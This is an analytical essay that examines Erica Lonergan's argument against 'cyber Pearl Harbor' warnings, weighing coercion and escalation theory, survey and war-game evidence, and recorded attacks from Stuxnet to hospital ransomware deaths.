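# Erica Lonergan's case against "cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings

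## What the warnings say and what Lonergan disputes

A "cyber Pearl Harbor" is a hypothetical, sudden cyberattack that does catastrophic physical damage to a country's critical infrastructure, such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications. The name refers to Japan's surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet in December 1941. American officials and security experts have warned of such an attack since the early 1990s, and some use "cyber 9/11" in much the same sense. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, is one of several scholars who think these warnings overstate what cyberattacks can do. She put her view most briefly in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (2022), an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* published seven weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

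The word "cyberattack" is part of the trouble, because people use it for very different acts. Cyber espionage means breaking into networks to steal information without disrupting or destroying anything. A disruptive or destructive attack stops systems working, wipes data or damages equipment. Espionage can do a country great harm, but a cyber Pearl Harbor would have to be destructive.

### The metaphor from 1991 to 2021

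The security writer Winn Schwartau coined "Electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying before Congress in 1991, according to the *Journal of Information Warfare*'s profile of him. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the metaphor from that year to the eve of Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. Its meaning hardly changed over those 25 years, and it referred to catastrophic physical effects from attacks on critical infrastructure. Government officials did the most to keep it in use, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically. Those claims were often vague about who would attack and often lacked supporting evidence. But James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress months before the 2016 operations that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, as Lawson and Middleton recalled in an opinion article for C4ISRNET, a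 defence news site.

The best-known "cyber Pearl Harbor" warning came from Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, who spoke to business executives in New York on 11 October 2012. In that speech, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), he said a cyberattack by a state or an extremist group "could be as destructive as the terrorist attack on 9/11". He said attackers who gained control of critical switches might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He called the combined result a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would "paralyze and shock the nation".

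To support his warning, Panetta said that intruders had already got into the control systems of some American infrastructure, and he described a virus that had just ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company. He cited no attack that had killed anyone; the deaths were all in his scenario. His worst case also had several cyberattacks landing "in combination with a physical attack on our country", a condition people tend to leave out when they quote "cyber Pearl Harbor". He was also promoting a bill, calling the time "a pre-9/11 moment" and urging Congress to adopt the Cybersecurity Act of 2012.

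Christopher Wray's comparison was looser. In June 2021, ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, had just halted Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, and struck the meat company JBS. Wray, then director of the FBI, said in an interview that the bureau was investigating about 100 types of ransomware, Axios reported in *FBI Director Wray compares ransomware threat to 9/11* (2021). He saw "a lot of parallels" with the 2001 attacks, but the ones he named were in the response, which focused on disruption and prevention and was a responsibility that government shared with companies and ordinary Americans. KTVZ's *Wray sees 'parallels' between challenge posed by ransomware attacks and 9/11* (2021) reports that he likened the challenge to 9/11 and asked for similar urgency. He did not predict a similar death toll. Lonergan's one-line summary, that he compared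 the threat from ransomware to the attacks, matches the headlines but is a little unfair to him.

### Earlier sceptics, and what Lonergan added

Critics have doubted the metaphor for nearly as long as it has existed. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (1998), George Smith judged the government's evidence of American vulnerability "shaky at best" and observed that the menacing scenarios had not happened.

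In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) gave the charge its usual name when they accused Washington of threat inflation, which means describing a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. They drew a comparison with the run-up to the Iraq War, when officials put nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under the label "weapons of mass destruction" and so tied an unlikely but terrible danger to more likely but less serious ones. Brito and Watkins saw similar looseness in the talk about networks. A prominent think-tank commission had pointed out that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins replied that a probe is the digital equivalent of trying a doorknob, and that the count is not evidence of a breach or even of a problem.

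The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2013) criticized the pessimists' reasoning in *The Myth of Cyberwar*. He wrote that they argue "from opportunity to outcome", showing that something could happen without asking whether anyone able to do it would gain by it. Many such works had appeared by the time Lonergan wrote for *Foreign Affairs*. The Cato Institute's reading list, *The Cyberskeptics*, includes Thomas Rid's 2012 article *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2015 book by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness that used data on cyber incidents, and a 2017 paper on coercion that Lonergan, under her earlier name of Borghard, wrote with Shawn Lonergan.

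Earlier sceptics had mostly argued that cyberattacks achieve less than people fear. Lonergan's main addition was to argue that they can also help rivals in a crisis stay out of war, because a state with a grievance can respond with a cyberattack that is ambiguous, mostly temporary in its effects and unlikely to kill. She developed the subject at length in a book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*.

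She has also worked on cyber policy for the US government. According to her Columbia biography, she taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, had a placement with US Cyber Command, and was a senior director on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created to devise a national cyber strategy. She was later a lead writer of the Defense Department's 2023 cyber strategy.

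### Three claims in one metaphor

People who invoke Pearl Harbor are usually making at least three claims at once. The first is that cyberattacks can cause mass harm, by killing large numbers of people or leaving a country in lasting ruin. The second is about coercion, the use of threats or limited harm to stop an adversary from acting (deterrence) or to make it act (compellence). The third is about escalation, a rise in the severity of a conflict, here from cyberattacks to armed force.

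Any one of the three claims can be true without the others, so evidence about one settles little about the rest. A blackout that killed thousands might make a government more stubborn, and a harmless intrusion might start a war if the victim mistook it for the start of an invasion.

Lonergan most firmly disputes the claim about escalation. The assumption that cyber operations play a central role in provoking or extending war "is wrong", she wrote in *Foreign Affairs*, because rivals had gone through hundreds of cyber incidents without any escalating to war. She credited this partly to a "firebreak", a line between cyberattacks and armed force that both sides recognise, much as they recognise a threshold for nuclear weapons. But she allowed that escalation could still happen, and that the risk might grow if the war in Ukraine made great-power competition worse.

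Lonergan was more careful about coercion. She wrote that scholars had found "little evidence" that cyber operations coerce effectively, and that the limits of such operations "should cast doubt" on the idea that Washington could use them to change an adversary's behaviour.

Lonergan wrote that cyberattacks had "never caused direct physical harm", that she knew of one indirect death, and that cyber operations "rarely break things, and don't kill people". The last claim sounds like a universal rule, but it is based on the record up to April 2022 and a general point that effects on data seldom become effects on the physical world. Elsewhere in the article she said only that the "overwhelming majority" of attacks will not be cataclysmic, which allows for a minority that are. She did not estimate how bad the worst case could be.

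Lonergan herself also confused the danger of a devastating cyberattack with the danger of one escalating into war. Her article cites Panetta and Wray under the heading "The Myth of Cyber-Escalation" as examples of the false assumptions she meant to correct. But Panetta described derailed trains and poisoned water, Wray was talking about criminals, and neither was predicting that a cyberattack would lead to war. Most of her evidence is a long record of governments declining to go to war over modest attacks, which cannot show that a devastating one is infeasible. Some sceptics have addressed deaths more directly. Gartzke cites Tim Maurer's estimate that cyberattacks will generally kill few people, and that a digital Pearl Harbor would kill fewer than the original did.

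Lonergan accepted that cyberattacks can disrupt companies, hospitals and utility grids in peacetime, that they have caused billions of dollars in economic damage, and that Russian and Chinese spies have used network intrusions to take large amounts of sensitive data. In her closing paragraph, she granted that attacks might "temporarily paralyze large information networks or even whole sectors of an economy", and said nobody should discount that possibility. Panetta had also spoken of paralysis. Their disagreement is about how long it would last and whether people would die, so much of her case depends on the paralysis being temporary.

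### What she thinks inflation costs

Lonergan thinks exaggerated warnings have distorted policy. Her main example is a pair of Russian operations. She classed Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election as an information operation that used cyber means, and the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian hackers got into government and corporate networks through a software supplier, as large-scale espionage. Senior American officials called both acts of war. The US government then responded to both in much the same way, by publicly naming the culprit, indicting people and imposing sanctions. She wanted responses that fit the operation and the adversary, since Beijing cares about different things than Moscow or Tehran does.

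The facts support Lonergan's complaint that the response was uniform better than they support her explanation, a habit of seeing every cyber operation as an existential threat. Sanctions and indictments are an odd response to an existential threat. By her own account, the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian diplomats in 2016, closed two facilities and turned down plans for a retaliatory cyber operation. Officials who talked about war and then imposed sanctions may have had few other options they were willing to use.

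Her other complaint concerns resilience, the ability to absorb a disruption and recover quickly. She wanted the United States to put more money and effort into resilience and less into retaliation, because she thought some attacks would get through and most would be survivable. She credited the government with real progress, including new agencies, but said that meaningful regulation of the private sector still had "a long way to go". The alarmists were hardly the obstacle to such regulation, since Panetta used his Pearl Harbor speech to ask for baseline security standards at power plants, water treatment works and gas pipelines.

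Lawson and Middleton describe a different harm. They argue that years of focusing on infrastructure left the country watching for the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election. They quote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who called the result a "cyber Maginot Line" that opponents easily walk around. Their argument is about where the country directs its attention, while Lonergan's is about how it responds. They have the better example, but neither argument establishes that calmer language would have produced better policy.

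### The Solarium report and the Cyber Force

Two items on Lonergan's own record seem to conflict with her argument. The first is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020), which opens with a short story by Peter Singer and August Cole. In the story, a Senate aide looks out over a wrecked Washington. Hackers have poisoned the Potomac, flooded the low-lying parts of the city, flown drones into crowds and caused a toxic rail accident in Baltimore. The aide is drafting a bill that refers to "massive loss of life" and borrows its language from laws passed after 9/11 because that is "the closest anyone can think of as a parallel".

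Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, had already described this genre of hypothetical stories, usually about attacks on critical infrastructure, that serve as cautionary tales for policymakers. This story is a very clear example. The co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, took the same tone in their letter, writing that a major attack would do "lasting damage" exceeding that of California's fires, the Midwest's floods and the Southeast's hurricanes.

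Later in the report, the commission's assessment is more restrained. It says that China could, at the extreme, cause "localized, temporary disruptive effects on critical infrastructure" for days to weeks, such as by disrupting a gas pipeline. Lonergan would agree with that assessment and with many of the recommendations, which include more resilience, a plan to restart the economy after an attack, and a national cyber director, whose office she later welcomed in *Foreign Affairs*. But the commissioners had more confidence in coercion than she would. "Deterrence is possible in cyberspace", the co-chairs declared, and the report describes great powers putting pressure on rivals by threatening blackouts.

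The story and the letter in the 2020 report conflict with Lonergan's critique, but the report's assessment mostly does not. It is unclear how far she was responsible for the story and the letter, since she was a senior director rather than a commissioner and other people signed them. Her 2022 article does not criticise the commission, but its opening example of what Washington gets wrong is King, who had co-chaired the commission, expressing surprise at a Senate hearing that Russia had not taken down Ukraine's grid.

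Lonergan also campaigns for a US Cyber Force, a new branch of the armed forces. In *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force*, a monograph for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Lonergan and Montgomery (2025) argue that the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services each recruit and train their own cyber personnel but treat the job as peripheral. As a result, they argue, Cyber Command, which runs operations, gets people of uneven skill and struggles to keep the good ones. For their previous report, they interviewed more than 75 serving and retired officers, most of whom blamed this arrangement for the military's poor readiness.

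The executive summary and the opening chapter make their case without appealing to mass casualties. The closest they come to an alarm is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American critical infrastructure. Officials regard it as pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. Lonergan and Montgomery cite it to show the "urgency and scale of the challenge", but do not say that it would cripple the country. Her other statements on the subject are similar in tone. Lonergan and Ma (2025) warned that each year of delay leaves the military "underprepared for modern conflict". In *Here is what a separate cyber force could look like* (2025), she explained the early planning to Federal News Network by saying that nobody should be "scrambling to build the aircraft as we're flying it".

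The monograph and the critique are compatible on mass harm, but they are harder to reconcile on how much cyber operations matter in war. In 2022 Lonergan complained that officials treat cyber operations "like any other weapon of war", and wrote that they have "at most a supporting rather than decisive role" in armed conflict. In 2025 she and Montgomery wrote of "the centrality of cyberspace for modern warfighting" and proposed a service that "fights and wins in cyberspace" and deters threats there. By July 2026, according to Columbia's summary of a DefenseNews article, she objected to a military structure that "still treats cyberspace as a secondary supporting function".

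These positions can be reconciled. A military branch can play a supporting role and still be badly run and short of skilled people, and a force can deter attacks by being hard to damage, even if it cannot punish the attacker. But the word "centrality" claims more than her earlier argument supports, and readers of both texts can reasonably ask which one describes the wars she expects.

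## Why cyberattacks rarely coerce or start wars: the theory and its tests

Lonergan's doubts about cyber coercion start from the fact that coercion usually fails, whatever tool a state uses. In *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) list four conditions for success. The coercing state has to make clear what it wants and what will happen if it doesn't get it. The threat has to be credible, so the state needs both the means and the will to carry it out. The threatened harm has to outweigh whatever the target gains by defiance. The target also has to believe that the harm will stop if it complies, and Lonergan and Poznansky think this may be the hardest condition to meet. The list is standard. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* has the same four conditions and adds that the target needs to know how long it has to comply.

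Lonergan and Poznansky name three problems with using cyberattacks to coerce: attribution, the loss of access that comes with warning, and effects that are mostly small and reversible. Suppose a state threatens to black out its neighbour's capital with a cyberattack unless the neighbour pulls troops back from a border. If the state hides its identity, the neighbour may not know whose demand to meet. If it announces the threat, the power company will start looking for intruders and may shut them out. Unlike a missile, a way into a particular network becomes useless once a state shows it off. If the attack goes ahead, the power may be back within hours, as it was after Russia's 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, and few governments would give up a border position over that. Their reasoning extends to reassurance, since the neighbour would struggle to check that the hackers had left.

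Ransomware fits this theory poorly, because criminals regularly use it to coerce companies. Their demand is explicit, nobody doubts a threat they have already carried out, and paying may cost less than weeks of lost business. Reversibility, which Lonergan and Poznansky count as a weakness, helps the criminals, because the victim is paying to have the damage undone. But criminals only want money, whereas a government will put up with a lot of disruption before it gives up territory or an ally. The theory is therefore much stronger for large political demands than for small ones.

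### Why the same weaknesses limit escalation

Erica and Shawn Lonergan made the parallel argument about escalation in a 2019 article, calling cyber operations "imperfect tools of escalation". Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, summarise the argument and agree that it helps explain why cyber conflict had not yet escalated into war. A government that wants to hit back may have no cyber capability ready for the right target. If it has one, the effects are uncertain and often limited. Using it also reveals the vulnerability it exploits, which the other side can then fix. Few military responses seem appropriate, because bombing a country over a brief outage looks disproportionate.

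The Lonergans developed the argument in their book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), which disputes the common view that cyberspace is dangerously prone to escalation. Secrecy is important to their case. Replying in *Foreign Affairs* to the many analysts who worry that anonymity lets aggressors provoke a war, Lonergan wrote that secrecy can also help governments manoeuvre in a crisis without inflaming opinion at home, and can give them time to find out whether the other side will negotiate.

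She calls one use of this "accommodative signalling", in which a state acts on a grievance but in a way that avoids escalation. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis*, it works best alongside other kinds of signal. In one of Lonergan's examples, observers noticed more Iranian cyber activity within a day of the United States withdrawing from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Most of it was reconnaissance and probing for weaknesses. She suggested that the activity was largely symbolic if Iran meant the Americans to notice it, and ordinary spying if not. Secret operations are generally hard to interpret as messages because the intent behind them is unclear.

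### The Iran crisis of 2019

A better example came in June 2019, when Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, over concern that they might kill about 150 people. According to press reports, the United States instead hacked Iranian computer systems to make further attacks on tankers harder. Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis cite a *New York Times* report that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large, direct retaliation and allowed only cyber activity. Lonergan inferred that the cyber operation may have seemed less risky because it was unlikely to kill anyone.

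Her inference is reasonable, but the case doesn't show that the cyber option prevented a war. Trump gave the likely deaths as his reason for cancelling the strikes, so he might have cancelled them even without a cyber option. If so, the United States did slightly more with the hack than it would have done without it. The calm also lasted less than seven months, by which time an American drone strike had killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general, and Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq.

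### Incident counts, surveys and war games

In *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (Gambrill and Schroeder 2022), an Atlantic Council collection of expert views, Lonergan said that war games, statistical analysis, surveys and case studies had found little support for the idea that cyber operations cause escalation. In *Foreign Affairs*, she made a similar claim about coercion. The studies differ a good deal in how much they can prove.

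The main statistical source is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a catalogue of operations between pairs of rival states that Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen maintain. Valeriano and Jensen used it in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Cato Institute, 2019). Their version has 272 major operations from 2000 to 2016, of which 148 were espionage, 89 disruption and 35 "degradation", meaning attacks that damage the target's systems or capabilities. The three researchers found that rivals tend to respond only to lower-level incidents, and that the responses are usually tit-for-tat and aim to check the intrusion rather than dominate the opponent.

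More than half of those operations were espionage, which rarely starts wars by any method. Only 35 were degradation attacks, the kind closest to what the Pearl Harbor warnings describe. If each had carried an independent 8 percent chance of starting a war, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of no war. Governments also choose operations they expect to get away with, so the record partly reflects their caution. And a dataset of known incidents misses secret threats that worked.

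Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment on the American public. They compared reactions to attacks that had the same effect, such as the destruction of a power plant, but used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack. This is the most direct evidence for the firebreak that Lonergan describes, because only the method of attack varied, not the damage. But the experiment measured what ordinary Americans think about an imaginary attack. After a real one, a president would have intelligence briefings and face an angry public, and opinion in Beijing or Moscow might be different.

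Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, used simulations and surveys to test whether cyber operations give decision-makers a reason to use military force in a crisis. They concluded that cyber operations do not, and that they offer a "valuable escalatory offramp". The book chapter *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* describes the format of such survey experiments, in which respondents face a militarised crisis and choose from a wide range of responses. This format can show which options people regard as mild, but it is much less informative about how the targeted government would interpret the choice.

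In war games by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Schaffer, decision-makers in hypothetical crises were likely to use their cyber exploits against an adversary's nuclear systems. States that fear such attacks might give commanders authority in advance to launch nuclear weapons, or automate the response. Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo (2022) describe this research in *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence*. Lonergan's statement that war games provide little evidence of escalation needs a qualification, because players who prefer hacking to bombing may still choose the most dangerous target to hack.

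### Why leaders keep trying

Lonergan and Poznansky criticise sceptics of cyber operations as well as enthusiasts. They argue that sceptics tend to judge cyber operations in isolation and forget how badly the alternatives perform. Years of sanctions on North Korea have achieved little. Sanctions helped bring Iran to a nuclear agreement in 2015, but that took a large group of countries and a long time. Germany's bombing of London failed, and the United States lost the Vietnam War despite dropping millions of tons of ordnance. Work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann suggests that even nuclear threats often fail to change an opponent's calculations.

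Leaders use these tools anyway because they lack better ones, and a cyber operation lets them show that they are doing something without sending troops. A Carnegie Endowment paper on Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine offers a similar explanation, drawing on Robert Pape, who attributed the lasting appeal of coercive bombing to bureaucratic interests and "political pressures for cheap solutions". But Lonergan and Poznansky point out that avoiding risk weakens coercion, because an adversary who sees a leader doing so will doubt that leader's resolve.

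Their comparison would be more useful with numbers. They say that cyber is "especially problematic" but "not uniquely limited", and never estimate how often it succeeds compared with sanctions or air strikes. A government should treat a tool that works one time in four very differently from one that works one time in fifty, even though both "often fail".

Lonergan and Poznansky apply the argument to China. In their 2023 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies said that if Beijing thought war was imminent, it would almost certainly consider cyber operations against critical infrastructure in the United States to slow American decisions, cause panic and interfere with troop movements. Lonergan and Poznansky doubt that this would make Washington back down, and think it just as likely to rally the public as to divide it. But China has few other ways to strike the American homeland directly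 and might try anyway. They say sceptics have not fully dealt with this possibility, and that the United States should keep investing in defence and resilience because of it.

*Minding the Gap* (Lonergan, 2025), which won the *Journal of Strategic Studies*' annual prize for the best essay by a junior faculty member, returned to the difference between what scholars and officials believe. According to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026), she compared the academic literature with American policy debates from the mid-2010s through 2024. She found that many practitioners remained optimistic about coercing others through cyberspace and tended to overestimate how well adversaries could do it. She argues that such errors could lead to bad strategy or make rivalries less stable. The article reviews existing arguments, so it adds little new evidence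 on whether cyber coercion works, but it offers hypotheses about why states might attempt it despite the poor record.

But Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo had noticed in 2022 that civilian officials were keener than generals on using cyber operations to send messages. Senator Angus King said he wanted someone in Moscow to worry that "we're liable to get whacked in some way by those Americans". General Paul Nakasone, who then ran Cyber Command, also favoured imposing consequences, but said that traditional deterrence "does not comport to cyberspace". A few public statements are thin evidence for a general pattern. If the pattern is real, it would matter most in a nuclear crisis, when civilians decide what signals to send.

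### Signalling in a nuclear crisis

Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo think that a hidden cyber operation against nuclear command systems would probably not cause escalation. Such operations are difficult, the other side is unlikely to discover one at the worst moment, and they seldom do permanent damage. An operation meant as a signal lacks the secrecy and small effects that normally make cyber operations safe, because the other side has to notice it and its effect has to be serious to be convincing.

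In its 2020 nuclear policy, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after an attack on critical sites that would undermine its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo cite experts who believe this includes cyberattacks. Even if Russia did not use nuclear weapons, it might disperse its forces or delegate launch authority, which would make an accident more likely. Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo urged the Biden administration to tell Russia plainly that the United States would not carry out operations of this kind, such as disruptive attacks on early-warning satellites.

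Their warning about visible operations is more convincing than their reassurance about hidden ones. A government in a nuclear crisis is likely to search its networks harder than usual, and finding an intruder could make it fear for its weapons even if nothing has been damaged. They themselves report James Acton's argument that a state may be unable to tell espionage from preparation for an attack, and may feel it must use its weapons or lose them.

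### Does past restraint predict future restraint?

Healey and Jervis usually side with the pessimists, but they agree that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with military force, and that cyber operations can relieve pressure in quiet times. They object that nearly all the evidence comes from quiet times. Major powers have mostly wanted to avoid fighting each other since the Cold War ended, so their restraint may have extended to every weapon and had little to do with the nature of cyber operations.

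Healey and Jervis see several ways this could change. States are competing more aggressively in cyberspace, and one of them could set off a crisis by going too far. As evidence, they note that the central American cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018. A crisis with other causes could persuade governments to use capabilities they had been saving. Once war seemed likely, each side would have a reason to attack first, before the other could fix its vulnerabilities. They call this reversal the "escalation inversion" and compare it to the mobilisation timetables of 1914. They even read the Kreps and Schneider survey as a warning that an adversary may be tempted to try a destructive cyberattack if Americans won't take it too seriously.

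Healey and Jervis quote the historian Lawrence Freedman, who asks what an attacker would gain after the first strike, since the victim would respond even while struggling to restore power. They think it hardly matters whether a surprise attack would work if leaders believe it might. This is a good reply, and Lonergan's own research strengthens it. If officials overestimate how well cyber coercion works as much as she says in *Minding the Gap*, they are more likely to gamble on an attack that scholars would expect to fail.

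The strategist Michael Fischerkeller raised a related objection in the same Atlantic Council collection as Lonergan. He agreed that cyber operations rarely escalate in day-to-day competition, but saw "no empirical evidence" that this holds in militarised crises. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* defines these as situations in which a strategic national interest is at stake, war is more likely and time is short. Iran in 2019 arguably qualifies, so "no" evidence is too strong. But one confrontation between very unequal powers is weak evidence about a clash over Taiwan. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that any new escalation risk from cyber capabilities would be most likely to appear in a Chinese-American crisis, and the two countries had not had a military crisis since both acquired offensive cyber capabilities.

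Lonergan concedes part of this. In *Foreign Affairs* she wrote that escalation depends as much on how the target perceives an operation as on what the attacker intended. She advised Washington to avoid operations that adversaries might mistake for the start of a military strike, or at least to explain their purpose. The Lonergans' book also has a chapter on plausible escalation scenarios in warfighting. They have defended accommodative signalling in *Security Studies*, replying to a response from Cunningham (2022), *Accommodative Signaling in Cyberspace and the Role of Risk*.

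The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue that the same logic that makes cyberwar a limited tool in most situations makes it "incredibly destabilizing in rare situations". Healey, one of the pessimists, put the chance of cyber conflict escalating into a war between Russia and NATO at less than 10 percent in *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* (2022). That estimate is modest, but still an enormous risk when the war would be between nuclear powers.

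### Damage without coercion or war

Lonergan and Poznansky accept that a cyberattack can fail to coerce anyone and still do enough damage to be worth preparing for. The theory of escalation can't rule out a disaster, because it rests on the assumption that a cyberattack's effects will usually be limited. Bombing a country may look disproportionate after a brief outage, but it wouldn't after an attack that killed thousands of people.

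The theory of coercion can't rule out a "cyber Pearl Harbor". An attacker who wants concessions has to make a demand, prove it can carry out the threat, and offer to stop. An attacker who only wants to do harm, or to slow an army down for a few days, doesn't need to do any of this and can keep its access secret until it strikes.

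## What recorded attacks have done in peace and war

No recorded cyberattack has come close to a cyber Pearl Harbor. Lonergan illustrates the limits of cyberattacks with a few famous cases, but some support her argument much better than others.

### The attacks Lonergan cites

The most physically destructive attack in Lonergan's *Foreign Affairs* article is Stuxnet, malicious software that made centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz speed up and slow down. She points out that even this rare attack on machinery did less damage than a minor missile strike. But Levite (2023), in *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting*, counts the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme among American and Israeli operations whose planners aimed for precise, local effects. Because its planners deliberately limited the damage, Stuxnet is poor evidence of how destructive a cyberattack could be.

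In 2013, North Korea's "Dark Seoul" attack disrupted South Korean banks and media companies. The South Korean government did little more than blame the North, as it had after a 2011 attack that flooded government and bank websites with traffic. This restraint supports Lonergan's claim about escalation. The attacks tell us little about whether cyberattacks can cause mass harm, since people can manage for a while without television or online banking.

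Russia's 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid is more relevant to the Pearl Harbor warnings. It showed that hackers can cut power and that engineers can restore it within hours. But a short, local blackout is a poor guide to the effects of a national one. In 2019 a blackout hit at least 18 Venezuelan states. Hospitals struggled to run life-saving equipment, and 26 people reportedly died, six of them children. President Nicolás Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed a decaying grid and a fire that destroyed transmission lines, according to *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. A cyberattack probably did not cause the blackout, but one with the same effect could kill people in the same way.

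NotPetya, Russian malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, is the case that least fits Lonergan's view that cyber operations have limited effects. It hit shipping, energy, finance and government around the world and cost more than $10 billion. Levite says it remains unclear whether Russia intended the damage abroad, failed to foresee it or didn't care. He adds that militaries can predict the effects of bombs fairly well but have made much less progress in predicting those of malware. Still, $10 billion was only about one ten-thousandth of the world's annual output, so the damage was nowhere near economic ruin.

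### Ukraine since 2022

Lonergan's article relies on two attacks from the first weeks of the full-scale war in Ukraine. As the invasion began, hackers linked to Russia disrupted Viasat, an American company that supplied satellite internet to Ukraine's military. The outage was temporary, and Lonergan says it did not meaningfully affect the military's ability to communicate. In early April, Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, got into the systems of a company that delivers power to two million Ukrainians, but defenders stopped the attack before it did any damage. This second case is evidence that good defence works, but weaker evidence that attacks on power grids are harmless.

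Sandworm did better in 2022. RUSI's commentary describes how the unit timed power disruptions to coincide with Russian missile strikes, then used data-wiping software to add to the damage. In late 2023 Russian military intelligence knocked Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, offline. The company restored service within days, and the attack jeopardised the attackers' long-held access to its networks. Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, calls the effect largely symbolic. He finds that most Russian cyberattacks during the war hit civilian and government services, and that they hardened Ukrainian resolve.

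The war in Ukraine is good evidence for Lonergan's view that cyberattacks play a supporting role in war. Russia had years of access and practice, yet its hackers added little to the effect of its missiles. The same may not be true in other wars. Levite warns that Russia has an unusual approach to cyber warfare, and that Ukraine's defenders were experienced and had a lot of foreign help. A country attacked for the first time, without that help, could do worse.

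### The death in Germany

Lonergan wrote that cyberattacks had never directly caused physical harm. She presumably meant harm to people, since she had just described Stuxnet's effect on centrifuges. She knew of only one indirect death, that of a German patient in 2020 whose treatment was interrupted by a ransomware attack.

On 11 September 2020, a ransomware attack prevented Düsseldorf University Hospital from admitting a woman with an aortic aneurysm. She was taken to a hospital in Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, and died shortly after she arrived, according to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. Prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation, consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed events minute by minute. Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, concluded that she was so ill when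 the ambulance collected her that she would have died at either hospital. "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome," he told *Wired*, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020).

Hartmann's conclusion was public 17 months before Lonergan's article appeared, so Lonergan should have counted no deaths instead of one. Her mistake made cyberattacks look slightly more dangerous than the confirmed record did.

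But confirmed cases are a poor measure of deaths from delayed care, because doctors can rarely tell whether a delay killed a seriously ill patient. Comparing large groups of patients works better. A study of American marathons, described by Krebs on Security (2019), found that ambulances carrying heart patients to hospitals near the route took 4.4 minutes longer on race mornings. Patients admitted to those hospitals on marathon dates were also more likely to die within 30 days. Ransomware attacks also divert ambulances, so there was already reason in 2022 to suspect that they had caused deaths nobody had confirmed.

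### Synnovis and the hospital studies

In June 2024 a Russian criminal gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. By late September, when services were back to near normal, the two worst-affected hospital groups had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident clinical impact in south east London* (2024). The Independent reported that health officials later confirmed that 170 patients had suffered harm.

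One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital trust investigated and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. A contributing factor need not have been decisive, so the finding is weaker than the headlines suggested, but it is much firmer than anything in the German case.

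The best statistical evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?*, a study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay of 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They looked at patients already in hospital when staff discovered an attack, because neither the patients nor the hospital could have planned around it. These patients tend to be sicker than those who went home earlier, since long stays are more likely to overlap with an attack. The researchers therefore measured the gap between equivalent groups at hospitals that were not under attack, and attributed only the difference between the two gaps to the ransomware.

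The death rate at attacked hospitals rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21 percent, compared with other hospitals in the same state. This increase narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (P=0.07). The increase was 1.2 points, or 36 percent, compared with hospitals attacked later. It was larger still in the 31 attacks that news reports had linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) published the final version in an economics journal. Its abstract, as reprinted by Marginal Revolution, gives an increase of 34 to 38 percent.

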